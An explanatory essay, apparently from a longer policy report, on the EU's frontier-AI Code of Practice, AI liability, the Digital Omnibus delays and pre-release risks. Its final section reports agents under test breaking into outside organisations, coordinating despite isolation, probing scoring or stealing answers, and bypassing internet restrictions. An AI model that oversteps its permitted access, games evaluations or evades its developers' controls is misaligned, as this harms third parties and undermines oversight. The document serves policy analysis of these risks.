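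Groups concerned with catastrophe were fairly content with the third draft. *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* criticised it for treating misalignment as only potentially relevant and for ignoring interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. A commenter from an organisation that supported the Code replied that colleagues were "generally happy", since loss of control and weapons were both on the mandatory list, and that interpretability techniques were not yet good enough to prescribe. The commenter also thought that, apart from copyright, most of the draft matched leading companies' existing safety policies, which made it more reasonable for them to sign.

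The final text of July 2025 is a compromise. Every signatory must assess four "specified" risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more harmful;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

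A signatory must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which are systemic. The Code names examples to consider, including discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and the concentration of power. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination but may conclude that it is not specific to the most capable models, a conclusion it cannot reach about biological weapons. This disappointed rights groups, but it helps reduce catastrophic risk because a provider can no longer concentrate on lesser harms and leave out the gravest.

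### The Safety and Security chapter, step by step

The chapter has ten commitments, which are easiest to understand through an example. Suppose a fictional company, Halden, is training a general-purpose model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It notifies the Commission on 2 March and plans to release the model on 15 June. All of Halden's figures are invented.

#### The framework and the tiers

Halden first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk. The Code requires the company to approve this document internally within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. The first deadline falls earlier, so Halden must finish by 30 March, eleven weeks before the planned release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

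The most important part of the framework is the set of systemic risk tiers. For each of the four specified risks, a provider must define levels of danger that it can measure, base them at least partly on what the model can do, and include at least one level that the model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards that each level would require. Halden adopts these tiers for biological weapons:

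| Tier | Test result | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Novices complete a harmless substitute for dangerous laboratory work less than twice as often with the model as with a search engine | Training the model to refuse dangerous requests |
| 2 | Novices complete it at least twice as often | Filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks for sensitive uses, weights kept private |
| 3 | Specialists with the model solve confidential design problems that they cannot solve without it | No release |

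Halden must also forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. Its earlier models are all in tier 1, so it must estimate when one will reach tier 2. The Code accepts a range of dates or a probability distribution and allows companies to use joint forecasts or surveys. Halden estimates a 60% chance of reaching tier 2 within twelve months. Such forecasts give the AI Office time to recruit biologists or commission tests before a dangerous model arrives. They also help officials judge how far to trust later forecasts, for example if several companies predict 2028 and reach the tier in 2026. But providers face no consequence under the Code for a bad forecast, and predicting a late date is convenient for them.

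The framework must also assign responsibility for risk. Halden's head of research can be responsible for managing the dangers that research creates, but the Code recommends that an executive with no role in research or products monitor that work. A board committee oversees both, and an internal auditor checks whether the arrangements work.

#### Testing and estimating the risk

During training, Halden runs short automated tests at trigger points it set in advance, such as each time the computation used doubles. In April the model's biology scores rise sharply, and the company brings forward the full assessment that the Code requires before release.

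Halden writes scenarios of how someone might misuse the model, then gathers evidence from the scientific literature, past incidents and competing models. Next it tests the model itself. The Code requires an independent external evaluator to take part, with some exceptions. The testers have to draw out as much of the model's capability as a realistic attacker could, so Halden gives them a version that doesn't refuse requests. According to the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

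Of the novices who use the model, 24 of 60 complete the laboratory task, compared with 15 of 60 who use a search engine. The model makes success 1.6 times as likely, below Halden's limit of two. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.7, so the true figure could easily be above the limit. The Code deals with this through a safety margin, which must allow for weak testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. Halden had decided to treat any result above 1.5 as tier 2, so the model goes into tier 2.

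The company must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Suppose its analysts expect five groups a year to attempt an attack, and think the model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 2%. The model then adds 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every twenty years. If each attack would kill 10,000 people, that is an average of 500 extra deaths a year. Nobody can estimate such figures with any confidence, but an official can dispute a particular assumption once it is written down. The Code also accepts a label such as "unlikely, high impact", which gives the official much less to dispute.

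#### The decision whether to proceed

A signatory promises to continue with the development, release or use of a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If it has not, it must add safeguards, restrict or cancel the release, or withdraw a model that is already on the market, and then repeat the assessment. (How far this applies before release is a separate question, because the Act exempts much of that period.)

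Halden adds the filters and identity checks its framework prescribes for tier 2. It also pays testers to try to get around them, because the Code requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Halden estimates that these safeguards would stop nine in ten attempts and so cut the added deaths from 500 to 50 a year. The company itself, rather than a licensing authority, decides that this is acceptable, and it goes ahead.

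Providers can skip some of the work, including external evaluation, for a model that scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks and creates no new way of causing harm. Any model on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference, even if nobody assessed it under the Code, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Halden cannot skip this work because its biology scores are higher than those of its older models.

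#### Protecting the weights

The Code turns the fourth duty in Article 55, adequate cybersecurity, into a Security Goal that specifies which attackers a company must be able to resist. At a minimum, these include insiders and an outside group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with good equipment but no prior access to the company. A 2024 RAND study places that outside group at the third of five levels, and the operations of leading states at the top two. A signatory must also consider "other expected threat actors", so it could hardly ignore foreign intelligence services, but the Code does not require it to be able to stop them.

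The required measures include a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, limits on the number of people with access, background checks and isolated environments for running the model. Insiders include AI models as well as employees, so Halden has to guard against its own model copying itself to outside systems.

Security duties end once a company publishes a model's weights. They also do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. There is little point in guarding capabilities that are already public, but open models follow so closely that a closed model that has fallen behind the frontier might lose its protection within a few months. The exemption also does not state which abilities to compare, and Halden's model could be average overall but still the best available at biology.

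#### The report to the AI Office

Halden sums up the process in a Model Report. The company must justify its decision in detail, state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, describe its tests and safeguards, and include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. The samples help officials check whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly designed test. The report also describes Halden's plans for developing the model over the next six months. If the model is among the company's most capable, Halden must normally update the report every six months.

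A company need only send the report to the AI Office by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and the full version up to 15 business days later. An official who finds Halden's figure of 50 deaths unacceptable will therefore often learn of it after the public can already use the model. The public will learn less, since a company has to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticised this limit for greatly reducing outside scrutiny.

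#### Incidents after release

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines that run from the day a company first knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
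| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Suppose Halden discovers on 1 September that an intruder has copied its weights. The first report is due by 6 September, and updates are due at least every four weeks after that. If Halden has taken all the corrective measures it can by 20 November, the final report is due by 19 January.

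Ten days is a long time for the kind of harm Halden's tiers cover. If infections doubled every three days, an outbreak would grow about tenfold before the deadline. The deadlines are outer limits, and the words "without undue delay" still apply, but a shorter deadline for suspected biological incidents would add little to companies' burden.

The Code also requires companies to report the theft of a model's weights within five days, whereas Article 3 of the Act counts such a theft as a serious incident only if one of the listed harms follows. Companies still do not have to send the AI Office an incident report after a near miss, though they may have to reassess their framework and update their model report.

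### What experts thought would work

While the experts were drafting the Code, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 specialists for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asking which safety measures they expected to be effective. The researchers collected measures from the literature, discussed an early list of 37 at a workshop in California, and settled on 27, ranging from filtering training data and making models forget dangerous knowledge to checking customers' identities. The specialists had expertise in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons, or discrimination. About 41% worked in academia, 39% in non-profit organisations and 8% in industry.

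Respondents rated how effectively each measure would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons ranging from chemical to nuclear, and harmful bias. They could also mark a measure as technically infeasible, and they chose their preferred combination of up to ten. Eight measures were both rated highly and chosen often. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks.

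| Measure | Agreed it would be effective | Considered it feasible | In the final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | 98% | Reports to authorities required |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | 99% | Required |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% | 98% | Required, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | 99% | An example of a healthy risk culture |
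| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% | 97% | Outside assurance "as appropriate" |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | 59–79% | 99% | Required in some form |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% | 97% | Providers set their own |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | 98% | An example of a safeguard |

At least 91% of the specialists surveyed considered each of the 27 measures feasible, but they only had to judge whether a measure was technically possible. A technically possible measure can still be expensive or easy to evade.

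Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. This sets the chances of adoption and enforcement in the formula for expected benefit to 100%, leaving only the risk reduction if everyone complies. The results indicate that reduction only roughly, because they give the share of respondents who consider a measure effective, not the size of its effect. If 91% agree that incident reporting is effective and 62% agree about audits, audits could still prevent more harm.

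The survey also had only six respondents from industry (8%), so it offers little evidence about what the measures would cost a company. Several of the researchers worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules, and they selected the respondents. The four risks in the survey did not include loss of control, which became one of the four that every signatory to the Code must assess. The survey gave the drafters good reason to include outside audits and incident reports, but no evidence of how strict either should be.

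### Who signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, called the Code's copyright rules an overreach and signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

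Meta refused to sign on 18 July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. A few days earlier, IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* had reported Virkkunen's appeal to companies, in which she said, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." The remark offered little reassurance to people who had wanted a stricter Code. No leading Chinese developer is on the list of signatories either, which matters because Chinese laboratories publish many of the strongest open models.

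The chapter currently affects fewer companies than the figure of 21 suggests. Many signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, probably have no model above 10^25 FLOP, so the safety commitments do not affect them yet. In a statement accompanying the final text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs said they had written the chapter for only 5 to 15 providers. If the threshold stays the same, it will cover companies with far fewer staff than the drafters had in mind.

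Still, most American frontier developers signed. One commenter on *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* had predicted that they might leave the EU or withhold their best models if the rules became too burdensome. The signatures count against that prediction only for rules this mild. The Code asks companies to follow limits that they write themselves, so it would have been surprising if many had left the European market over it.

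### Companies set their own limits

The Code leaves each provider to judge how much risk is acceptable. Halden decided that 50 additional deaths a year was acceptable, but another company could decide that five was too many. The tiers have the same problem. Halden treats a result of 1.6 as a reason for strict safeguards, but a competitor with a limit of three would release the same model with ordinary refusals. Both could follow the Code if they explained their choices. Bas's 2023 proposal had also required the remaining risk to be acceptable, but with independent experts involved.

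CSET still saw value in the tiers, arguing that a company that has to set its limits in advance cannot relax them when a release is near. It pointed out that almost every leading company had left acceptable levels of risk undefined before the Code. This argument is partly right. The AI Office has Halden's tiers eleven weeks before release, before the company has its test results. But a signatory may update its framework at any time, as long as it records what changed and why and sends the new version within five business days. Halden could therefore raise its limit from two to three in May, but officials would notice, and it would have to give a reason unrelated to its release date.

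The main defence of the arrangement is that nobody at the regulator could have set better limits in 2025. The chairs' statement supports this. It praised the AI Office's staff but said that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. The chairs wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team responsible for the Act to grow to 200, with faster hiring and higher pay, as at the UK's AI Security Institute. A limit that officials chose without that expertise might have been meaningless within a year, and it might have led more companies to refuse to sign, as Meta did even without such a limit.

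However, the argument that companies know more applies to only part of what the Code leaves to them. Designing a test and interpreting its result take technical knowledge, and Halden has more of it than any official. Whether the public should bear a risk of 50 deaths a year is a political question, which Halden's engineers have no special claim to answer. Medicines regulation separates the technical work from the political decision and leaves the decision to a public authority. Markus Anderljung, one of the Code's vice-chairs, had in 2023 proposed licences for the most capable models, so the drafters knew of the alternative. But they could not have adopted it, since a code only fills in existing duties and Article 55 does not give anyone the power to approve a model.

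Most specialists surveyed by Uuk and colleagues thought that limits set by a third party would be effective, but they supported them less strongly than incident reports and did not have to propose numerical limits.

The Code often requires signatories to match the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond what providers generally accept as best practice. This should raise standards over time. If one company develops a better test for biological risk, the others will find it hard to defend an older one. The requirement applies to methods such as testing and estimation, and has less effect on how much risk a company tolerates. If the leading companies all loosen their limits together, there is no stricter example to point to.

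The knowledge argument is also weaker in 2026 than in 2025, because the AI Office now holds the signatories' unredacted frameworks and, unlike any outsider, can compare their tiers for the same risk. It could propose a minimum tier for biological weapons, based on the stricter half of what companies have already accepted, and companies could still adopt stricter tiers. The chairs recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, so mid-2027 would be a natural date for a revision. A revision would not need a vote in Parliament or the Council, but companies would have to keep signing.

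### The Code in practice in 2026

Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. Such an outline shows how a company interprets its commitments, but not whether it keeps them.

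Even the commitments that look simple have needed interpretation. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), published in October 2026, fifteen months after the final text, examines one of the ten commitments, the one on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It applies the usual methods of legal interpretation, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist for providers. The checklist would help Halden assign responsibility for risk, but not decide how much risk to accept, which falls under a different commitment.

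The EU's GPAI taskforce discussed "marginal-risk clauses" in companies' frameworks at its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such a clause allows a company to change its safety approach if a competitor releases a capable but possibly unsafe model. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 already contained one. The AI Office told signatories that they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

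A marginal-risk clause counts only the risk that a model adds to a world that is already dangerous, whereas Halden's promise under the Code concerns the risk from its own model. The reasoning behind the clauses has some merit. If a rival offers the same help with pathogens without filters, an attacker will use the rival's model, and Halden's filters protect almost nobody. But if two companies both have such a clause, either can drop its safeguards once the other does, and each can then cite the other as a reason not to restore them. A third company that releases a similar model adds even less risk by this measure. The AI Office could limit the damage by requiring companies to notify it before using a clause, and by taking enforcement action against the first unsafe release rather than accepting it as a new baseline for everyone else.

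## 2025–2026: Liability withdrawn and deadlines postponed

The Code of Practice lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable. Liability law can make providers more cautious, because a company that must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. The Commission proposed liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. It then persuaded Parliament and the Council to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

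### Making developers pay for risk

The fictional company Halden illustrates the incentive. Without filters and identity checks, its model would add one successful attack every twenty years, with 10,000 deaths each time. If courts awarded €3 million per death, an attack would cost €30 billion, or €1.5 billion a year on average. The safeguards stop nine in ten attempts, avoiding €1.35 billion of damage a year. A company that had to pay in full would buy them at any price below that, without an official having to set a limit. It would also have reason to look for safeguards that no regulator had thought of.

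However, Halden does not have €30 billion. If it is worth €5 billion, it can lose no more than that, so the safeguards save it only €225 million a year. It would refuse to spend €500 million a year on them, although society would gain far more than that. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". The problem grows with the size of the disaster, so liability gives developers the least incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. A developer worth hundreds of billions could pay the damages from Halden's attack, but a pandemic that killed five million people would cost €15 trillion at the same rate, most of the EU's annual output. After a permanent loss of human control, there might be no court to hear the claim.

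Compulsory insurance is the best-known answer. Insurers will charge careless developers more and can require tests before offering cover. But insurers have limited capital too, and no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. The likely result is an arrangement like the one for nuclear accidents. Under the Paris Convention, nuclear operators in much of western Europe must hold cover for at least €700 million per accident, governments add public money up to a further limit, and victims bear any remaining losses.

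An AI industry fund would collect money before a disaster. Banks in the EU's banking union, for example, had paid about €78 billion into a fund for failing banks by the end of 2023. An AI fund would help victims, but it would encourage caution only if riskier companies paid more, which would require someone to measure the risk.

The American law scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when a small accident shows that a developer was running a much larger risk. The company would then pay while still solvent. Most continental European legal systems disfavor damages that exceed the victim's loss, so the EU would probably need a new law for this, and courts would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen.

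### The 2022 proposal

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) presented liability as an economic incentive to comply with safety rules. The proposal left each country's law on fault in place and made it easier for victims to prove their case. Suppose AI software in a waterworks adds too much of a chemical and residents fall ill. Under ordinary fault-based law, they must prove that the provider did something wrong, that this produced the wrong dose, and that the dose harmed them. The provider holds most of the evidence. The proposal would have changed the case as follows:

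1. The residents show that their claim is plausible. A court can then order the provider of a high-risk system to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test records, even before they sue.
2. The records show that the provider skipped accuracy tests that the AI Act requires. This establishes fault.
3. If it is reasonably likely that the missing tests affected the dose, the court presumes that they did.
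4. The provider can rebut the presumption, for example by proving that a valve had jammed.
5. The residents must still prove that the dose made them ill.

According to a European Parliament summary of the proposal, disclosure would have covered only necessary and proportionate evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

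Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) criticised vague thresholds such as "plausibility" and the lack of a common definition of fault. It also pointed to a recital that excluded damage caused by a human assessment when the AI system had only given advice. In a case of catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist attack that followed a chatbot's instructions, victims would probably have had to prove their case without the presumption, because the terrorist would have been a person acting on advice.

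The proposal also left strict liability (liability without proof of fault) and compulsory insurance for a later review. Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission, citizens, consumer groups and academics who answered its consultation strongly supported combining strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate. Even Parliament's version was designed for ordinary accidents, since it capped total compensation for deaths and injuries from a single operation of a system at €2 million.

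### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Member states and Parliament had made no significant progress on it since 2022. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that the withdrawal became final in July, after some governments and members of Parliament had failed to save the proposal. Commission Vice-President Virkkunen argued that the directive would have led member states to apply the rules in different ways. Every directive carries that risk, because governments have to turn it into national law. The Commission could have proposed a regulation instead, as some scholars suggested.

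Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach", according to the law firm Wiggin. Some members of the internal market committee welcomed the withdrawal and called the proposal unnecessary and premature, though the committee voted to continue work on AI liability.

The announcement coincided with the AI summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation and met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Tiemo Wölken, a German member of Parliament, asked for the Commission's documents on the decision and sued when he did not get them. The timing is suspicious, but more than two years of deadlock would be enough to explain the withdrawal. American pressure may have affected when the Commission withdrew a proposal that was already unlikely to pass.

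### The Product Liability Directive

Victims can still use the EU's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault for defective products, expressly including software. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and the law firm Covington (2025) expects it to lead to more claims.

A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court presumes a defect if the company withholds evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, or if the product fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Importers and authorised representatives in the EU are liable alongside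 a foreign manufacturer.

Several of the directive's rules would help the victims of a large disaster. A company cannot reduce its liability because a third party, such as an attacker, also contributed to the damage. Neither a contract nor national law can cap what the company owes. The old directive let governments set a ceiling of 70 million ECU, the forerunner of the euro, for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect. If the liable company is insolvent, governments may, but need not, use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public money.

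The gaps are also large:

- It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property and data used for professional purposes. Verfassungsblog adds that it does not cover pure financial loss. Much of the damage from a cyberattack on companies would therefore fall outside it.
- A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is strongest for new dangers. A developer that still controls the model, however, must keep up with later discoveries.
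- It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.
- A company that never placed the product on the market is not liable under the directive, which would exclude many accidents with models still inside the laboratory.

No court has yet decided whether a chatbot is defective because it helped someone make a weapon. A breach of Article 55 might count as a breach of a mandatory safety requirement, and a claimant would argue that it does. If courts agreed, the directive would give companies a reason besides the Commission's fines to take the Code seriously.

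### The campaign for a pause

On 3 July 2025 more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson rejected the idea the next day, and the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned.

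In September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, made a narrower request. His 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness had shaped the Commission's programme. He thought the first rules had caused few problems and the Code had brought clarity, but he wanted the Commission to pause the rules on high-risk systems. The United States was also applying pressure, and in August President Trump had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

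The European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on 19 November 2025. The high-risk rules would start once the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council kept those final dates but dropped the flexible start. This was an improvement because companies help write the standards, so tying the start date to the standards would have rewarded delay.

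Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reported that negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed over products already covered by EU safety laws. They reached an agreement in May. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a letter of 13 May in which the Council promised to approve the agreed text. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

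### What the Omnibus changed

| Subject | Before | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Covered directly by the AI Act | Mostly moved to machinery law, which must gain equivalent requirements by 2 August 2028 |
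| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | In force since August 2025 | Unchanged |

For some systems, the delay lasts longer than the dates suggest. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, a company that has lawfully sold one unit before that date may keep selling the same type and model afterwards. Recruitment software released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

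The Omnibus also strengthened some duties. Besides the ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent, it requires a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. National authorities can fine suppliers that do not comply. In 2021 the software company that adapted GPT-3 for recruitment had no right to such an agreement. The requirement helps with ordinary product faults but does not address the risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen.

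### New powers for the AI Office

The AI Office gained the most authority, and it now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they are built on. One example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own models. Exceptions include systems for law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The office also supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

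For these systems, it can demand documents, order a company to give access to a system and explain it, appoint outside experts, and enter and seal business premises in the EU. It can also accept commitments from a company and make them binding. It can impose fines and, for continued disobedience, daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It must publish its decisions and the penalties.

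These powers concern finished systems, while the safety duties in Article 55 concern the underlying models. The Commission has separate powers over models, which the Omnibus did not change. The benefit for catastrophic risk is therefore indirect. Officials may use information from an inspection only for the purposes of the AI Act, but since Article 55 is part of the Act, evidence about a chatbot could presumably support a case about its model. The right to enter premises applies only within the EU, and most of the leading laboratories are elsewhere. Parliament and the Council promised the office "adequate resources" but did not specify an amount.

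### Objections from civil society

In November 2025, 127 civil-society groups and trade unions called the Commission's wider digital package, which also covered data protection, the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. They objected that the AI part would leave people unprotected for longer against systems that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims, and would reward companies and governments for being late. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring companies to register Annex III systems that they consider harmless. Critics feared that nobody outside a company would then know that it had exempted itself.

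Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty, but these companies no longer have to summarise their reasons in the register. The groups did not stop the deadlines from being postponed. For catastrophic risk, the postponement matters most for AI that controls electricity, gas or water supplies, where a failure could harm many people at once. In most other high-risk uses, the delay harms individuals through separate decisions about them.

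### Late standards and late governments

The legislators justified the delay by citing undisputed problems. Without a harmonised standard, a company has no presumption of compliance. It must decide for itself what "adequate accuracy" means, without knowing whether the authorities will agree. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025.

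CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act, on 30 July 2026. It sets requirements for a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to ensure that its products meet the rules. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, almost eighteen months after the Commission's original deadline. The standards bodies were still developing related standards.

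A number of governments, including Germany's, also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. A company whose product needed an outside check could have been legally required to get one when no approved body existed to do it.

### Why the rules on model providers survived

The recitals give the legislators' reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, but not for leaving the duties for general-purpose models unchanged. The explanations that follow are therefore inferences.

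The simplest explanation is that the duties for models did not depend on the missing parts. They had applied since August 2025, companies could follow the Code to meet them, and a single office in Brussels supervised compliance. Draghi's request supports this explanation, since he separated the two sets of rules on much the same grounds.

The number and location of the affected companies probably also mattered. The safety duties for models fall on a few providers, most of them American. The high-risk rules affect far more companies, including banks, hospitals and manufacturers in every member state, which can complain to their own governments. The withdrawn liability directive would also have covered ordinary companies that use AI. However, Mistral signed both the July letter and the Code, so at least one European developer wanted a delay but was willing to accept the duties.

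American pressure explains the outcome less well. If it had been decisive, the Commission would probably have relaxed the rules that mainly affect American developers, but it relaxed the ones that mainly affect European companies. The US government may still have contributed to general support for simplification.

If missing standards were the main reason for the delay, the Commission should have little reason to request another delay once the remaining standards are ready. A further request then would suggest that opposition from the many affected companies was the stronger reason. Either way, a new safety duty has better prospects if it covers few companies and the AI Office can enforce it without waiting for 27 governments. Compulsory outside testing of the most capable models would meet both conditions, while a general liability law for AI would meet neither.

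## Summer 2026: Risks that arise before a model is released

Most of the safety duties that survived the AI Omnibus concern models already placed on the EU market. In 2026, however, several models broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were still testing them. Lawyers and EU officials have since given different accounts of how much of the AI Act applies at that stage.

### The 2026 incidents

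On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing website Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the attack had probably come from its own agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. The company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says the attack took place on 11–13 July, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files although they were supposed to work in isolation. About 700 of them had joined the attack. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures*, a July newsletter, had reported that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find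 out how the scoring worked. On either account, the agents broke into a real company in pursuit of an ordinary goal, a good test result.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), the tests dated back to April. They involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and malware from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth case at Anthropic in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026).

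The later cases at OpenAI seem to have done less damage. On 20 September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission, and OpenAI stopped the run (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press reported that the company's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

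Less is known about effects in the EU. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders in November that AI systems had attacked European IT systems. That month, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected.

In its newsletter, CeSIA blamed the incidents on the lack of compulsory independent evaluation, which the EU requires even for pressure cookers and bags of cement. Independent evaluation would have come too late here, because the models caused the damage while their developers were evaluating them. An outside evaluator would also have to keep the model contained during its own tests. The problem extends beyond the two companies involved, since the same newsletter notes that every leading model tested by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to cheat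 in cybersecurity exercises.

### Models at work inside the company

Companies do more with unreleased models than test them. Matteo Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. Pistillo and some colleagues there had drawn attention to internal deployment earlier that year in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025).

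Their main concern was the use of AI models in AI research. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, for example, runs on the company's Gemini models and has made training those models more efficient. A model is most useful for this work if it has access to the company's code, its chips and perhaps the software that monitors other models. If a model with hidden faults did much of the work, it could pass the faults on to its successors. Capabilities could also advance quickly inside one company without governments noticing, which would give a few people a great deal of power.

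All of this can happen before a model is released, so a rule that applies only once customers have access would not cover the period when the model may have the widest permissions and the fewest outside observers.

### What the Act covers before release

The Act's scope differs for AI systems and general-purpose models. (A system is a working tool, such as a coding assistant, that contains one or more models.) Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers that place a system on the market or put it into service, and putting into service includes a provider's own first use of the system in the EU. For general-purpose models, Article 2 lists only placing on the market. Article 3 defines this as supplying the model on the EU market for the first time, for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A model that only its developer's employees use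 does not obviously fit that definition.

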